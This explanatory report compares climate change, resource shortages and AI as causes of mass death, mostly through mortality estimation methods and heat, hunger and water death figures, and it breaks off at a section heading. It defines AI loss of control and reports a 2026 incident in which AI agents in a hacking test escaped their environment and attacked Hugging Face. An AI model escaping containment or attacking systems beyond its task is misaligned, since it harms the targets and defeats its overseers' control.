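# Climate Change, Resource Crises and AI Compared as Causes of Mass Death This Century

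## What is being compared, and how can deaths from such different dangers be counted on one scale?

Climate change and artificial intelligence (AI) are human-made dangers that researchers name as possible causes of mass death before 2100. As of autumn 2026, warming was already killing hundreds of thousands of people a year, according to estimates based on recorded temperatures and deaths. AI had killed far fewer, and fears about it rested mostly on forecasts.

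People disagree about whether climate change or AI is worse partly because they are counting different things. In September 2026, Chico Harlan of the New York Times quoted Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher and the author of *The Precipice*, who considers AI the greater risk among the things that could end humanity. Harlan also quoted Leah Stokes, who teaches environmental policy at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and who had argued a week earlier that climate change, unlike AI, is killing people now. They can both be right, because Ord's claim is about the chance that humanity ends and Stokes's is about deaths that have already happened. Ranking the two dangers requires measuring both in the same unit.

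### The parts of each danger

Climate change kills directly through heat, storms and floods, and through diseases that spread further as places warm. Researchers have measured deaths from heat best. The 2026 Lancet Countdown, a yearly assessment of health and climate, estimated that heat killed an average of 540,800 people a year between 2016 and 2023, and that human-caused warming was responsible for 68% of those deaths, about 369,900 a year (Mail & Guardian, *Climate change puts SA’s young and old at greater risk*, 2026).

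A warmer climate also kills indirectly. Drought ruins a harvest or empties a reservoir, and people die of hunger or dirty water. These deaths are harder to count, because a failed harvest kills few people where a government can buy and deliver grain. Fuel shortages are even harder to classify, since many have nothing to do with the weather. Niklas Höhne of the NewClimate Institute, quoted in LBC's *World faces ‘irrecoverable overshoot’ on warming without rapid action*, pointed to the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for Gulf oil, as a sign of how exposed countries are to geopolitics. Any death caused by the loss of that fuel would count toward resource crises but not climate change.

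Burning coal, oil and gas also fills the air with fine particles that damage hearts and lungs. The resulting deaths share a source with climate deaths, but they would happen even if carbon dioxide trapped no heat. There are enough of them to distort a comparison if they are counted as climate deaths. In India, fossil fuels cause more than a third of the deaths from outdoor air pollution, according to the Hindustan Times' *How climate crisis is hurting India more than the world*. Dozens of countries now have cleaner air, which saves about 323,000 lives there each year, according to Lancet Countdown researchers cited in The Pulse of NH's *Climate change is a ‘global health emergency’ and the harms are accelerating*, though increases elsewhere offset part of that gain. That is nearly as many lives as the researchers estimate are lost each year to heat caused by warming. The lives saved by cleaner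 air are a reason to close coal plants, but they should not be included in estimates of the toll of a warmer climate.

AI misuse means people deliberately use AI to kill, for example by designing a pathogen or attacking a power grid. The system may work exactly as its makers intended. In an accident, nobody intends harm, but a system that people depend on fails. Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, described to Harlan a slow accident in which people automate one process after another until everything runs by itself, and then something goes wrong. Loss of human control means an AI system pursues a goal its makers did not want, and people can no longer correct it or switch it off.

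*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) divides the causes differently, into misuse, misalignment (an AI system with the wrong goals) and systemic risk, which covers harms such as mass unemployment that arise as AI spreads through society and that no single actor intended. It treats accidents as something that makes every other risk worse. A separate category for accidents is more useful when counting deaths, because an AI system can kill people by accident without having the wrong goals or anyone misusing it. Most systemic harms are left out of the count unless they lead to hunger, war or the collapse of a vital service.

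People can agree on the facts of an event and still disagree about which of these headings it belongs under. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many commentators described this as machines going rogue. Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026), in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, reject that description. They argue that OpenAI bears full responsibility because it trained its models to persist, removed many safeguards and left the models running for weeks with too little supervision. On their account, the episode was closer to an accident caused by negligence than to an escape. If people had died, the choice between these descriptions would not have changed the death toll, but it would have determined whether a forecast of deaths from loss of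 control was correct.

### Excess deaths, premature deaths and years of life lost

Excess deaths are the deaths above the number that would have occurred without the cause in question. Death certificates almost never list climate change, so epidemiologists estimate the deaths it causes from death rates. If people die on hot days at R times the rate on mild days, the share of hot-day deaths due to heat is (R − 1)/R. When R is 1.1, that share is about 9%, though nobody can identify which deaths it includes. Warming also makes winters milder, so some studies report net temperature deaths, which are the extra deaths from heat minus the cold deaths avoided. The Lancet Countdown's totals include only heat deaths.

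A premature death is one that comes before the age the person could otherwise have expected to reach. Studies of air pollution favour this term because everyone dies eventually, and cleaner air only postpones deaths. A count of excess deaths can therefore shrink as the period it covers lengthens. If a heatwave kills a gravely ill man who would have died three weeks later, his death adds to the excess for that week but not to the excess for the year.

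Counting years of life lost weights each death by the years the person had left. If a woman of 82 with 8 years left dies in a heatwave and a child of 2 with 70 years left dies in a famine, each counts as one excess death, but the child's death counts almost nine times as much in years of life lost. Heat kills mainly the old, famine kills many small children, and a disaster that struck people of every age would fall somewhere between the two in years lost per death. Switching from deaths to years of life lost would therefore move heat down the ranking and famine up. Most forecasts about AI give deaths or a share of humanity killed, so a plain count of deaths is the only unit in which they can readily be compared with forecasts for climate change and resource crises.

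### Catastrophe, extinction and existential catastrophe

Forecasters use death-toll thresholds to define very large disasters. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with domain experts (specialists in a given risk) and superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range predictions). The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a death toll that leaves fewer than 5,000 survivors.

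With a little over 8 billion people alive, a catastrophe means more than 800 million deaths in five years, or about 160 million a year. That is over 400 times the number of yearly heat deaths that the Lancet Countdown attributes to warming. Because of the five-year limit, even a larger total may not count if the deaths are spread over a longer period. If climate change killed a billion people at an even pace over 75 years, about 67 million would die in any five-year period, which is less than 1% of humanity and too few to count as a catastrophe. A forecast that climate change has a low chance of causing a catastrophe is therefore compatible with an enormous death toll.

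Grey and Segerie use a different definition, calling a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's people and recovery remains possible. Being affected is a much weaker condition than being killed, and their examples include economic upheaval. They also list the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed 50 to 100 million people, or 3 to 6% of a world population of about 1.8 billion. That share is too small to meet the tournament's definition.

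Existential catastrophe is the widest of the three terms. It covers extinction, but also any permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects even if people survive, such as a permanent worldwide tyranny. Such an outcome might kill few people or none, so multiplying a probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 8 billion does not give expected deaths. People use "existential" more loosely in public debate. Stokes calls climate change an existential threat because it is already killing people, although current deaths do not make a threat existential under the strict definition. Hattiangadi and colleagues use the same label for irreversible warming.

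### Expected deaths

To set a measured toll beside a possible one, analysts multiply each possible death toll by its probability and add up the results:

E = Σ pᵢ × Nᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of outcome i, and Nᵢ is the number of deaths in that outcome. The outcomes must not overlap, and their probabilities must add up to 1.

A danger that is certain to kill 10 million people has an expected toll of 10 million. A danger with a 1% chance of killing 1 billion people and a 99% chance of killing nobody has the same expected toll, because 0.01 × 1 billion is 10 million. Philosophers and risk analysts disagree about whether dangers with equal expected tolls are equally important.

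Real dangers have more than two possible outcomes, and a rare one can contribute the most to expected deaths. Suppose a danger has a 90% chance of killing 10 million people, a 9% chance of killing 50 million and a 1% chance of killing 1 billion. Multiplying each chance by its death toll gives 9 million, 4.5 million and 10 million, so the least likely outcome accounts for over 40% of the 23.5 million expected deaths. Analysts call the risk of such unlikely but extreme outcomes tail risk. Both AI and climate change carry it, and an estimate of climate deaths based only on the most likely amount of warming leaves it out.

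The formula is only as good as the probabilities put into it, and these are much less certain for AI than for climate change. Estimates of heat deaths may be wrong by some modest factor. For AI, a 10% chance of a billion deaths gives 100 million expected deaths, while a one-in-a-million chance gives 1,000. Hattiangadi and colleagues hold that any rational estimate of the chance of AI doom should be minuscule, because nobody knows how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people across most intellectual work. Their premise supports a weaker conclusion. They describe the claim that AGI is near as highly uncertain, and great uncertainty about whether something will happen is a poor reason to put its probability close to zero.

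### Baseline, time window and attribution

To count the excess deaths from a danger, we have to estimate how many people would have died without it. The Lancet Countdown's two averages show how much the count depends on this baseline. The higher figure, 540,800, covers deaths linked to heat from any cause. To reach the lower figure, 369,900, the researchers compared estimated deaths with those they would expect at the temperatures of a world without human-caused warming, which the Hindustan Times notes they did for the first time in 2026. The baseline for AI is harder to picture. Suppose that a terrorist group has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic without AI and a 1.5% chance with it. The count should then attribute only the added half a percentage point of risk to AI. A strict count would also subtract the lives that AI saves through better medicine, just as a count of net temperature deaths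 subtracts the winter deaths avoided.

The time window changes the totals on both sides. The same heat estimates yield about 508,000 deaths attributable to warming in 2023, the worst year in the series, and nearly 3 million for 2016 to 2023 together. For a danger that might strike in any year, the window changes the probability. A risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 1% over ten years and about 7% by 2100. Stopping at 2100 also makes climate change look less deadly, because warming will go on killing people after that date and those deaths are not counted.

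Deaths must also be assigned to causes without being counted twice. Suppose a drought during a civil war leads to a famine that kills 100,000 people, and either rain or peace would have prevented it. All 100,000 deaths can be attributed to the drought and all 100,000 to the war, so adding the two totals gives 200,000. The same double counting can happen with climate change and AI wherever both contribute. Hattiangadi and colleagues expect fossil fuels to meet most of the extra energy demand from AI in the coming years. A heat death due to the resulting emissions could be counted under either climate change or AI, but must not be counted under both.

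### Current-policy warming

Every projection of climate deaths depends on how much warming is assumed. Current-policy warming is the rise expected by 2100, relative to pre-industrial times, if governments keep their current policies. The UN Environment Programme's Emissions Gap Report of October 2026 put it at 2.8°C, with further warming after 2100, according to the Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). Climate Action Tracker, an independent project that assesses governments' policies, estimated 2.7°C in November, up from 2.6°C a year earlier. The world has already warmed by about 1.4°C.

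Press accounts from September 2026, including Harlan's, gave 2.6°C, which matches the tracker's figure for 2025. In the headline of NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century*, the same number refers instead to the warming the UN expects if countries carry out their climate pledges in full, which they are not on course to do. If they also met their net-zero targets, warming would reach about 2.1°C by the UN's estimate and 1.9°C by the tracker's.

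The UN's outlook worsened over the year, and Anne Olhoff, a co-author of its report, gave two reasons: the United States formally left the Paris Agreement, and researchers revised past emissions upwards. But the outlook has improved since 2015, when Climate Action Tracker expected existing policies to lead to about 3.6°C of warming, according to the NewClimate Institute's *Little change in warming outlook now for four years*. The Lancet Countdown's researchers are more cautious about the improvement and give a range of 2.6 to 3.4°C for the end of the century. A projection of deaths under present policies should therefore start near 2.7 or 2.8°C and allow for more. Earlier projections assumed 4°C, which governments have since made less likely.

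## How many people does a warmer climate kill now, and how many by 2100?

Heat from human-caused warming already kills several hundred thousand people a year. Researchers' central projections for 2100 range from about one million to several million net temperature deaths a year, depending mostly on how much the world warms and how well people protect themselves. The much larger claim that 2°C of warming will kill a billion people comes from a different kind of calculation.

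### How researchers estimate temperature deaths

Researchers first estimate how many more people die on a day of a given temperature than on a mild day. The results form a U-shaped curve, with deaths lowest at a mild temperature and rising as days get colder or hotter.

Carleton, Jina and colleagues (2020) at the Climate Impact Lab describe one of the most detailed versions of the method in *Valuing the Global Mortality Consequences of Climate Change*. The figures here come from their 2022 revision. They collected death records from 40 countries that hold 38% of the world's people, mostly at the county or district level. Among people over 64, they found that a day at 35°C causes about 4.7 more deaths per 100,000 than a day at 20°C, and a day at −5°C causes about 3.4 more. The effects were much smaller among younger people. A town that exchanged ten days at −5°C for ten at 35°C would have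 47 more heat deaths and 34 fewer cold deaths per 100,000 older residents, a net increase of 13.

Hot places differ from cold ones in wealth, diet and medical care, so comparing their death rates directly would mislead. The researchers instead compare each district with itself in different years. In simplified form, their equation is:

M = g(T, C, Y) + q(R) + α + δ + ε

M is the death rate of one age group in one district in one year. T stands for that year's daily temperatures, C for the average temperature the area is used to, Y for income and R for rainfall. α accounts for anything permanently unusual about the district, δ accounts for shocks that hit the whole country that year, such as a flu epidemic, and ε is noise. The equation therefore measures whether a district's death rate is higher than usual in unusually hot or cold years. Since the weather varies more or less at random from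 year to year, such a link is good evidence that temperature causes the extra deaths.

The curve g also depends on climate and income, because people who often face heat prepare for it and richer people can pay for more protection. Carleton and colleagues estimate that a 30°C day raises the death rate of older people about 15 times as much in Seattle as in Houston. Air conditioning is universal in Houston, while in Seattle only 27% have it. The evidence for this adjustment is weaker than the evidence for the curve itself, because the researchers can't change a city's climate to measure the effect. They have to compare different places instead, and they describe the results as associations. Among older people, the effect of income is not statistically significant.

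They need the adjustment anyway, because death records are scarcest in poor countries, where heat is often most dangerous. They divide the world into 24,378 regions and predict a curve for each from its climate and income. They estimate that a 35°C day causes 11.7 deaths per 100,000 older people in the places without records, compared with 7.8 in the places with them. They also checked the model against India's records, which they had left out because the records do not give ages, and found that its predictions were somewhat low.

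For the future, they combine these curves with 33 projections of daily temperature and with forecasts of population and income. The deaths due to climate change are the difference between two death rates:

g(T₁, C₁, Y₁) − g(T₀, C₀, Y₁)

The subscript 1 marks a future year and 0 marks the period 2001–2010. Income takes its future value in both terms, so the effect of warming excludes the safety people would gain by growing richer in an unchanged climate. The U-shaped curve includes cold days, so the result already subtracts the deaths avoided as those days become rarer.

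### Deaths from heat today

The Lancet Countdown estimates heat deaths with similar curves, drawn from a mortality database that covers 129 countries. It estimates that heat killed a record 710,000 people in 2023 and attributes 71.5% of those deaths to climate change (Killick, 2026, *1.1.5 Heat-related mortality*). Without climate change, the total would have been around 200,000 (Cockerill, 2026, *Heat Deaths Reach Record High*). The share due to climate change rose from 55% in 2006–2015 to 68% in 2016–2023.

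These estimates assume that a hot day is as deadly now as it was when the older records were made. They will be too high if people have since bought air conditioners or learned to check on elderly neighbours, a possibility Killick acknowledges.

Researchers at Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine estimated that heat killed 50,391 people in 854 European cities between June and August 2026. They attributed 32,619 of those deaths (range 26,078 to 38,237) to human-caused warming, according to EconoTimes' *Study Ties 32,619 Modeled Heat-Related Excess Deaths to Human-Caused Climate Change* (2026). The same method gave 29,480 heat deaths in those cities in 2022 and 28,462 in 2003, the year of a notorious heatwave.

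About 45% of the dead were 85 or older, and about 833 were between 20 and 44. Nearly a third died in the two weeks from 17 June to 1 July, when the cities averaged 5.3°C warmer than usual for the season. The cities hold about 173 million people, roughly 40% of the population of the 30 countries in the study. The researchers warn against scaling the deaths up to a total for the continent because their sample is entirely urban.

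Warming also kills by means other than heat. In a commentary for *Nature Medicine*, the biologist Colin Carlson calculated that climate change had killed about four million people since 2000 through malnutrition, floods, diarrhoea, malaria and cardiovascular disease. A New York Times essay, excerpted on the website of the University of Chicago's energy policy institute (EPIC), describes his result. Carlson used a decades-old formula, so his total is rough. Adding it to the Lancet Countdown's total would also count some people twice, because many people killed by heat die of heart disease.

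### Deaths around 2050

*Human Health* (Grover-Kopec, Carleton and Greenstone), published by the Climate Impact Lab in March 2026, projects deaths from temperature in the middle of the century. It assumes that the world is on course for about 3°C of warming by 2100 and will be about 2.1°C warmer than pre-industrial times in 2050. It projects that temperature will then kill about 391,000 more people a year in low- and lower-middle-income countries than it did in 2001–2010, and about 39,000 more in richer countries, though the two groups will have roughly equal populations.

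The journalist Eric Roston points out that the report has not been peer-reviewed, although a journal reviewed and published its method in 2022. The geographer Cascade Tuholske, who took no part in the work, told Roston that it rightly draws attention to dangerous places that few people think of as the most vulnerable.

In Pakistan, one of those places, Grover-Kopec and colleagues project 51 extra deaths a year per 100,000 people, about as many as strokes cause there now. Faisalabad would have another 9,400 deaths a year, compared with 600 in Phoenix and 525 in Madrid. Niger has the largest projected national increase, at 68 per 100,000. Djibouti and Kuwait have similar climates, but the projected increase is 55 per 100,000 in Djibouti and 25 in Kuwait, largely because Kuwait is richer. In Scandinavia, milder winters would lower the death rate by more than 70 per 100,000.

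The world total is uncertain. The two headline numbers add up to 430,000 deaths a year, but Grover-Kopec and colleagues also give a global average of 1.4 extra deaths per 100,000 people, which would be only about 130,000 deaths in a world of a little over 9 billion. They do not reconcile the two figures. The Climate Impact Lab kept the larger figure in a second report, from July 2026. According to a news story on the lab's website (Climate Impact Lab, 2026), about 377,000 of the deaths would occur in 18 countries where people face extreme heat and cannot get enough electricity for cooling. Those countries, which include Pakistan, Bangladesh, Niger and Chad, now have about 676 million people.

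Even 430,000 is lower than the 508,000 heat deaths that the Lancet Countdown attributes to warming in 2023. The lower figure is not a forecast that warming will become less deadly, because the Countdown reports a gross count of heat deaths, while the Climate Impact Lab reports a net count that subtracts the cold deaths warming prevents. If warming causes 1,000 more heat deaths a year in some country and 900 fewer cold deaths, the gross count is 1,000 and the net count is 100. The contrast is sharpest in Europe. Grover-Kopec and colleagues expect most European countries to have fewer temperature deaths in 2050 than at the start of the century, yet warming killed tens of thousands of people in European cities in the summer of 2026. Both findings can be correct, because a study of June to August leaves out the deaths avoided in milder winters.

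The baselines also differ. The Lancet Countdown compares the present with a world without human-caused warming. The Climate Impact Lab compares 2050 with 2001–2010, when human-caused warming was already killing people. The Countdown estimates that climate change caused more than half of all heat deaths in 2006–2015, and a 2001–2010 baseline leaves most deaths from the warming that had already happened out of the total.

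Adaptation widens the gap further. The Countdown keeps its curves fixed, while Grover-Kopec and colleagues let theirs flatten as people grow richer and buy protection. They estimate that without economic growth, the global death rate would rise by 10.7 per 100,000 instead of 1.4. The 2050 projection therefore depends partly on poor countries becoming much less poor, and the toll in the Sahel or Pakistan will be higher if growth there falls short.

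An older, better-known projection, made by the World Health Organization (WHO) in 2014, is that climate change will cause about 250,000 deaths a year between 2030 and 2050. It includes deaths from undernutrition, malaria, dengue and diarrhoea as well as heat (Bressler 2021, *The mortality cost of carbon*). The Lancet Countdown's average for heat alone is already much higher, at about 370,000 deaths a year in 2016–2023. Part of the difference arises because the WHO projection allows for adaptation and the Countdown's estimate does not. Still, the WHO figure is too old to use as a central estimate of all deaths from climate change by 2050.

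### Deaths by 2100

Carleton and colleagues project that under a high-emissions scenario, climate change will raise the world's annual death rate by 73 per 100,000 people by 2100. In a world of 10 billion people, that would be 7.3 million deaths a year, a burden similar to that of all cancers today.

The figure depends heavily on assumptions about income and adaptation. With today's incomes and no adaptation, the increase would be 221 deaths per 100,000 people. Higher incomes lower it to 104, and adaptation to a hotter climate lowers it further to 73. The model assumes that hot days become much less deadly. In 2015, a 35°C day killed about 10.1 more people per 100,000 over age 64 than a day at the safest local temperature. In the model, that number falls to 2.4 by 2100.

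Carleton and colleagues also publish a higher figure, 85 per 100,000, which includes the cost of adaptation converted into deaths, so it is not a count of deaths alone. They infer that cost from what people choose to buy. Seattle's residents could install the same air conditioners as Houston's, but most have not, and the researchers infer that the protection would cost them more than it is worth to them. They use differences like this one to estimate what each region will spend as it warms, then divide that spending by the value US regulators place on preventing one death, adjusted for local income. The method assumes that people weigh these costs and benefits well and can rent whatever equipment they need, which is doubtful for poor families without credit.

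The table gives their results for 2100 under high emissions, per 100,000 people a year.

| Region | Change in deaths | Adaptation costs, converted into deaths | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 73 | 12 | 85 |
| Pakistan | 322 | 54 | 376 |
| Bangladesh | 214 | 35 | 249 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 121 | 11 | 132 |
| India | 61 | 2 | 63 |
| China | 1 | 18 | 19 |
| United States | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Europe | −96 | 91 | −5 |

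The number to compare with deaths from other causes is 73, because it counts only deaths and leaves out spending on things like air conditioning. The table also shows that the change in death rates would vary widely by place. Pakistan's rate would rise by more than four times the world average increase, while Europe's would fall.

An earlier summary by the Climate Impact Lab gave a much lower toll of 1.5 million extra deaths a year by 2100 if emissions continued on their past trend. It attributed about two-thirds of the total damage to spending on adaptation and one-third to deaths. In the 2022 revision, deaths account for most of the damage, 73 of the 85. The lab's estimate of yearly deaths rose several-fold between versions, which is a reason to treat any single figure for 2100 with caution.

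The figure of 73 additional deaths per 100,000 is the mean of the model runs, which is the right measure for calculating expected deaths. The median is only 42, because a minority of runs with very high tolls raise the mean. The middle 80% of runs range from 22 fewer deaths per 100,000 to 197 more.

The estimates above are for far more warming than current policies would bring. Carleton and colleagues also model a moderate scenario in which emissions stabilise, with warming much closer to the 2.7 or 2.8°C that now looks likely. The mean increase in 2100 is then 11 deaths per 100,000 people, or about 1.1 million deaths a year in a world of 10 billion. The median is 4, and the middle 80% of runs range from 36 fewer deaths per 100,000 to 62 more. The researchers therefore cannot rule out that moderate warming would reduce temperature-related deaths overall, though they think an increase is more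 likely.

Yearly rates do not show how many people will have died by the end of the century. Bressler, an economist at Columbia University, estimated that total by adding deaths to DICE, a widely used model of the economy and the climate. He reviewed 100 studies of climate and mortality and chose three of them: the WHO's report, a 2019 version of the Climate Impact Lab's study, and an epidemiological study that covers about 40% of the world's people. He then fitted a single curve to their projections:

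δ(T) = β₁T + β₂T²

Here T is the warming since pre-industrial times and δ is the percentage by which it raises the world's death rate. Because T is squared, each further degree raises the death rate by more than the one before. Bressler's central estimate stays at roughly 100,000 excess deaths a year below 2°C but exceeds four million a year at 4°C.

Bressler projects 83 million excess deaths between 2020 and 2100 if the world warms by 4.1°C, and 9 million if it warms by 2.4°C. His figures do not independently confirm those of Carleton and colleagues, because one of his three sources is an earlier version of their work. The New York Times essay on EPIC's website cites a Climate Impact Lab estimate of about 40 million deaths by 2100 on a moderate path, more than four times Bressler's total for 2.4°C.

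Current policies lead to warming between Bressler's two cases, closer to the cooler one. These studies suggest a net death toll from temperature in the tens of millions by 2100, with a real chance that it will be lower. They leave out deaths from hunger, thirst, power cuts, storms and war.

### The mortality cost of carbon

Bressler also asked how many people die because of a single extra tonne of carbon dioxide. He named the answer the mortality cost of carbon, and defined it as the number of excess deaths between 2020 and 2100 that one more tonne emitted in 2020 would cause. To calculate it, he multiplies four quantities for each year and adds up the results:

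MCC = Σ (∂δ/∂T) × (∂T/∂E) × L × d

The term ∂T/∂E is the warming that one more tonne of emissions causes in that year, and ∂δ/∂T is how much the death rate rises with a little more warming. L is the world's population, and d is the death rate it would have had without the warming.

On the path to 4.1°C, Bressler's central estimate is one death for every 4,434 tonnes, about as much as 3.5 average Americans emit in their lifetimes. At that rate, a million tonnes, roughly the yearly emissions of 216,000 cars, would cause 226 deaths. His low estimate is negative, meaning an extra tonne could save lives by making winters milder, and his high estimate is three times the central one.

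The number of deaths caused by a tonne of carbon dioxide depends on how much everyone else emits. Of the 226 deaths from a million tonnes emitted in 2020, only 5 fall between 2046 and 2050, when the world is about 2°C warmer than in pre-industrial times. Another 40 fall between 2096 and 2100, when it is 4°C warmer, because a little more heat kills many more people in a world that is already that hot. If governments held warming to 2.4°C, emissions in 2020 would cause less than half as many deaths, or one per 9,318 tonnes.

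### The claim that 2°C will kill a billion people

Joshua Pearce, an engineer at Western University in Canada, and Richard Parncutt, a musicologist at the University of Graz, have argued for a far higher toll. *Quantifying Global Greenhouse Gas Emissions in Human Deaths to Guide Energy Policy* (2023) presents their "1,000-ton rule," which is that every 1,000 tons of fossil carbon people burn will kill one person in the future.

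Parncutt (2023) argues in *A billion deaths from global warming* that burning a trillion tonnes of fossil carbon warms the world by 2°C, which will cause roughly a billion premature deaths over about a century. That is one death per 1,000 tonnes of carbon burned.

The step from carbon to temperature is sound as a rough estimate. By 2022 people had burned about 0.6 trillion tons of fossil carbon and the world had warmed by about 1.2°C, which is the same ratio. Everything else depends on the billion deaths, which are a starting assumption in this derivation, so the rule cannot be evidence for them. Yet Pearce used it that way in a 2023 press release from Western University, saying that anyone who takes the rule seriously and runs the numbers arrives at a billion premature deaths. The calculation gives that result because the rule was derived by dividing by a billion deaths.

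Pearce and Parncutt describe the rule as an order-of-magnitude estimate, and Pearce has put the likely range at 0.1 to 10 deaths per 1,000 tonnes. For a trillion tonnes, that is 100 million to 10 billion deaths, and the upper figure exceeds the number of people now alive. The estimate of a billion deaths is therefore too uncertain to treat as a measurement.

The figure of a billion deaths spread anyway. Roger Hallam, a founder of the protest group Extinction Rebellion, told the BBC that at 2°C mainly richer people would be responsible for killing about a billion mainly poorer ones. The climate writer Mark Lynas replied with the modellers' saying "garbage in equals garbage out" and argued that getting the science right would help climate activism. In the press release, Pearce cited the "scientific consensus" behind the rule, but the New York Times essay on EPIC's website says no such consensus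 exists. The essay puts more rigorous estimates in the tens of millions, and in the hundreds of millions only if they include deaths from fossil-fuel air pollution, which warming does not cause.

Pearce and Parncutt say that several studies are consistent with their rule of one death per 1,000 tonnes of carbon, and at first sight Bressler's is one of them. Bressler estimates one death per 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which contain about 1,200 tonnes of carbon, because a tonne of carbon becomes about 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide when it burns. Applied to a trillion tonnes of carbon, that rate gives about 830 million deaths.

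But Bressler's own total is 83 million, a tenth of that, and it is for a world that warms by 4.1°C. The multiplication gives too high a total because his rate is for one extra tonne on top of all the others, and most of the others do less harm. Suppose, for example, that warming kills nobody up to 2°C and (T − 2)² million people a year beyond that, where T is the warming in °C. At 4°C the toll is 4 million a year, and it is rising at a rate of 4 million per degree. Multiplying that rate by all 4 degrees gives 16 million, four times the real toll, because it counts the first 2 degrees, which kill nobody, as if they were as deadly as the last. At 2.4°C the same mistake makes the toll 12 times too high. The multiplication would give the right answer only if every degree killed the same number of people.

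Timing adds to the error. Bressler counts deaths only until 2100, so a tonne emitted in 2020 has 80 years to cause deaths, compared with ten for a tonne emitted in 2090. His rate for 2020 is therefore too high for nearly all later emissions when estimating total deaths by 2100. These two effects may not explain the whole gap. The rate also depends on how DICE turns emissions into warming, a part of the model that Bressler left unchanged and other researchers have criticised.

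His curve gives about 100,000 net deaths a year at 2°C. The claimed billion deaths in a century would require an average of 10 million a year, 100 times as many. Even Carleton and colleagues' high-emissions projection, for a much hotter world, reaches only 7.3 million a year in 2100, with a population of 10 billion.

Defenders of the larger number argue that such models count only the causes of death for which data exist, and so miss the worst ones. Bressler's model does leave out infectious disease, war, food supply and flooding, because he found too few projections that met his standards, and he expects that including them would raise his estimate. But for the billion to be right, those causes would have to kill nearly 10 million people a year at 2°C, about 100 times as many as temperature does in his model. Neither Parncutt's summary nor the rule provides evidence that they would.

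## How many people could shortages of water and fuel kill?

Unsafe water, hunger and smoke from household fires kill several million people a year, mostly in poor countries. Warming causes a small share of those deaths today. Projections of lost food suggest that it will cause more, possibly over half a million a year by 2050. Sudden fuel shortages are a separate danger. The war with Iran, which began in February 2026, pushed millions of people towards hunger within months, though aid agencies have mostly counted how many people are hungry rather than how many have died.

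### Deaths from unsafe water

Few people die of thirst. Most deaths linked to water happen because it carries germs or because people have too little of it to wash. WHO estimates that unsafe water, sanitation and hygiene cause at least 1.4 million preventable deaths a year. Diarrhoea caused over a million of these, and chest infections linked to unwashed hands another 356,000, according to Northeast Herald's *Improving access to water, sanitation and hygiene can save 1.4 million lives*. Undernutrition and intestinal worms caused the rest. WHO's death rates cover only 2019, and Our World in Data's *Death rate attributable to unsafe water, sanitation, and hygiene* (2025) lists the next update for October 2027.

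Poverty explains most of this toll. About 2.1 billion people lack safely managed drinking water, and 106 million of them drink untreated water from rivers, ponds and other surface sources. Kuwait has almost no fresh water of its own, yet few people there die this way because the country can pay for desalination and treatment.

Warming adds to the toll because many of the germs that cause diarrhoea multiply faster in the heat. Researchers estimate how much it adds by taking the rise in diarrhoea cases per degree from studies in developing countries, multiplying it by the warming, and applying the result to WHO's total, according to *Comparative Risk Assessment of the Burden of Disease from Climate Change*. WHO attributed 2.4% of the world's diarrhoea cases in 2000 to climate change, which implies about 47,000 deaths, according to *Valuation of Mortality Risk Attributable to Climate Change*.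 The same share of a million deaths would be 24,000. The share has probably risen since 2000 because the world is warmer, but fewer people now die of diarrhoea. In the 2014 projection discussed above, WHO expected climate change to cause about 48,000 diarrhoea deaths in 2030, falling to 33,000 in 2050 because it assumed that poor countries would grow richer.

Cholera spreads where floods, drought or fighting leave people with dirty water. Countries reported over 560,000 cases and 6,000 deaths in 2024, according to Smart Water Magazine's *New UN-Water GLAAS findings* (2026). Even if most cholera deaths went unreported, they would be a small part of the 1.4 million.

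### How drought becomes hunger

Farms use about 70% of the fresh water that people take from rivers and aquifers, so people usually experience a severe water shortage as a food shortage. Extreme drought affected 51.8% of the world's land for at least a month in 2025, the second-highest share on record, according to the Mail & Guardian. Gulf News' *Climate change must be declared 'global health emergency'* (2026) reports that satellites have detected major shifts in groundwater storage across 80% of land since 2003.

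Kaveh Madani, who directs the United Nations University's water institute (UNU-INWEH), argues that many places have moved beyond a temporary water crisis. His *Global Water Bankruptcy* (2026) describes river basins and aquifers that are losing the ability to recover. The institute's press release, *World enters era of global water bankruptcy*, compares them to households that have overspent their income and drawn down their savings.

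Suppose rain adds 100 units of water a year to an aquifer, farmers pump out 130, and 600 reachable units remain. The aquifer will last 20 years. If warming cuts the yearly refill to 90, it will last 15. Warming shortens the aquifer's life by five years, but pumping beyond the original refill still accounts for 30 of the 40 units lost each year. The real proportions vary from place to place. Governments often encourage overpumping by subsidising electricity for the pumps.

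Warming is the main reason glaciers are shrinking. Glaciers store winter snow and release it as water in the dry season. As they shrink, the rivers below first carry more water, then less as the ice runs out. Farmers downstream may plant more during the years of extra water and lose those harvests later.

An empty aquifer kills few people directly. It mainly does harm by leaving farmers without water to pump in a dry year, so the same lack of rain destroys more of the harvest and food prices rise. Moctar Aboubacar of the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, described this stage in allAfrica's *How the Mideast Crisis Is Deepening Hunger Far Beyond the Front Lines*: "The shelves aren't going to be bare." People can't afford what is on them. Poor families there spend 50 to 70% of their income on food. For a family that spends 60%, a 20% rise in food prices costs as much as losing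 12% of its income.

Parents cut back first on the most nutritious meals. Malnourished children then die of infections that better-fed children would survive. Even a 1% rise in food prices correlates with higher mortality among children under five, according to NDTV Profit's *The US-Iran War Is Making World Hunger Much Worse* (2026). At this stage, survival depends on wages, cash payments and food aid, which governments influence much more than the weather does.

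The Lancet Countdown estimates that drought and heatwaves left another 127.9 million people short of reliable food in 2024, according to Sakshi's *గ్లోబల్ హెల్త్ ఎమర్జెన్సీ!* (2026). That is the clearest measure of how much climate shocks already add to hunger, but it can't be used as a death toll because most people who go short of food survive.

### Projected deaths from lost food

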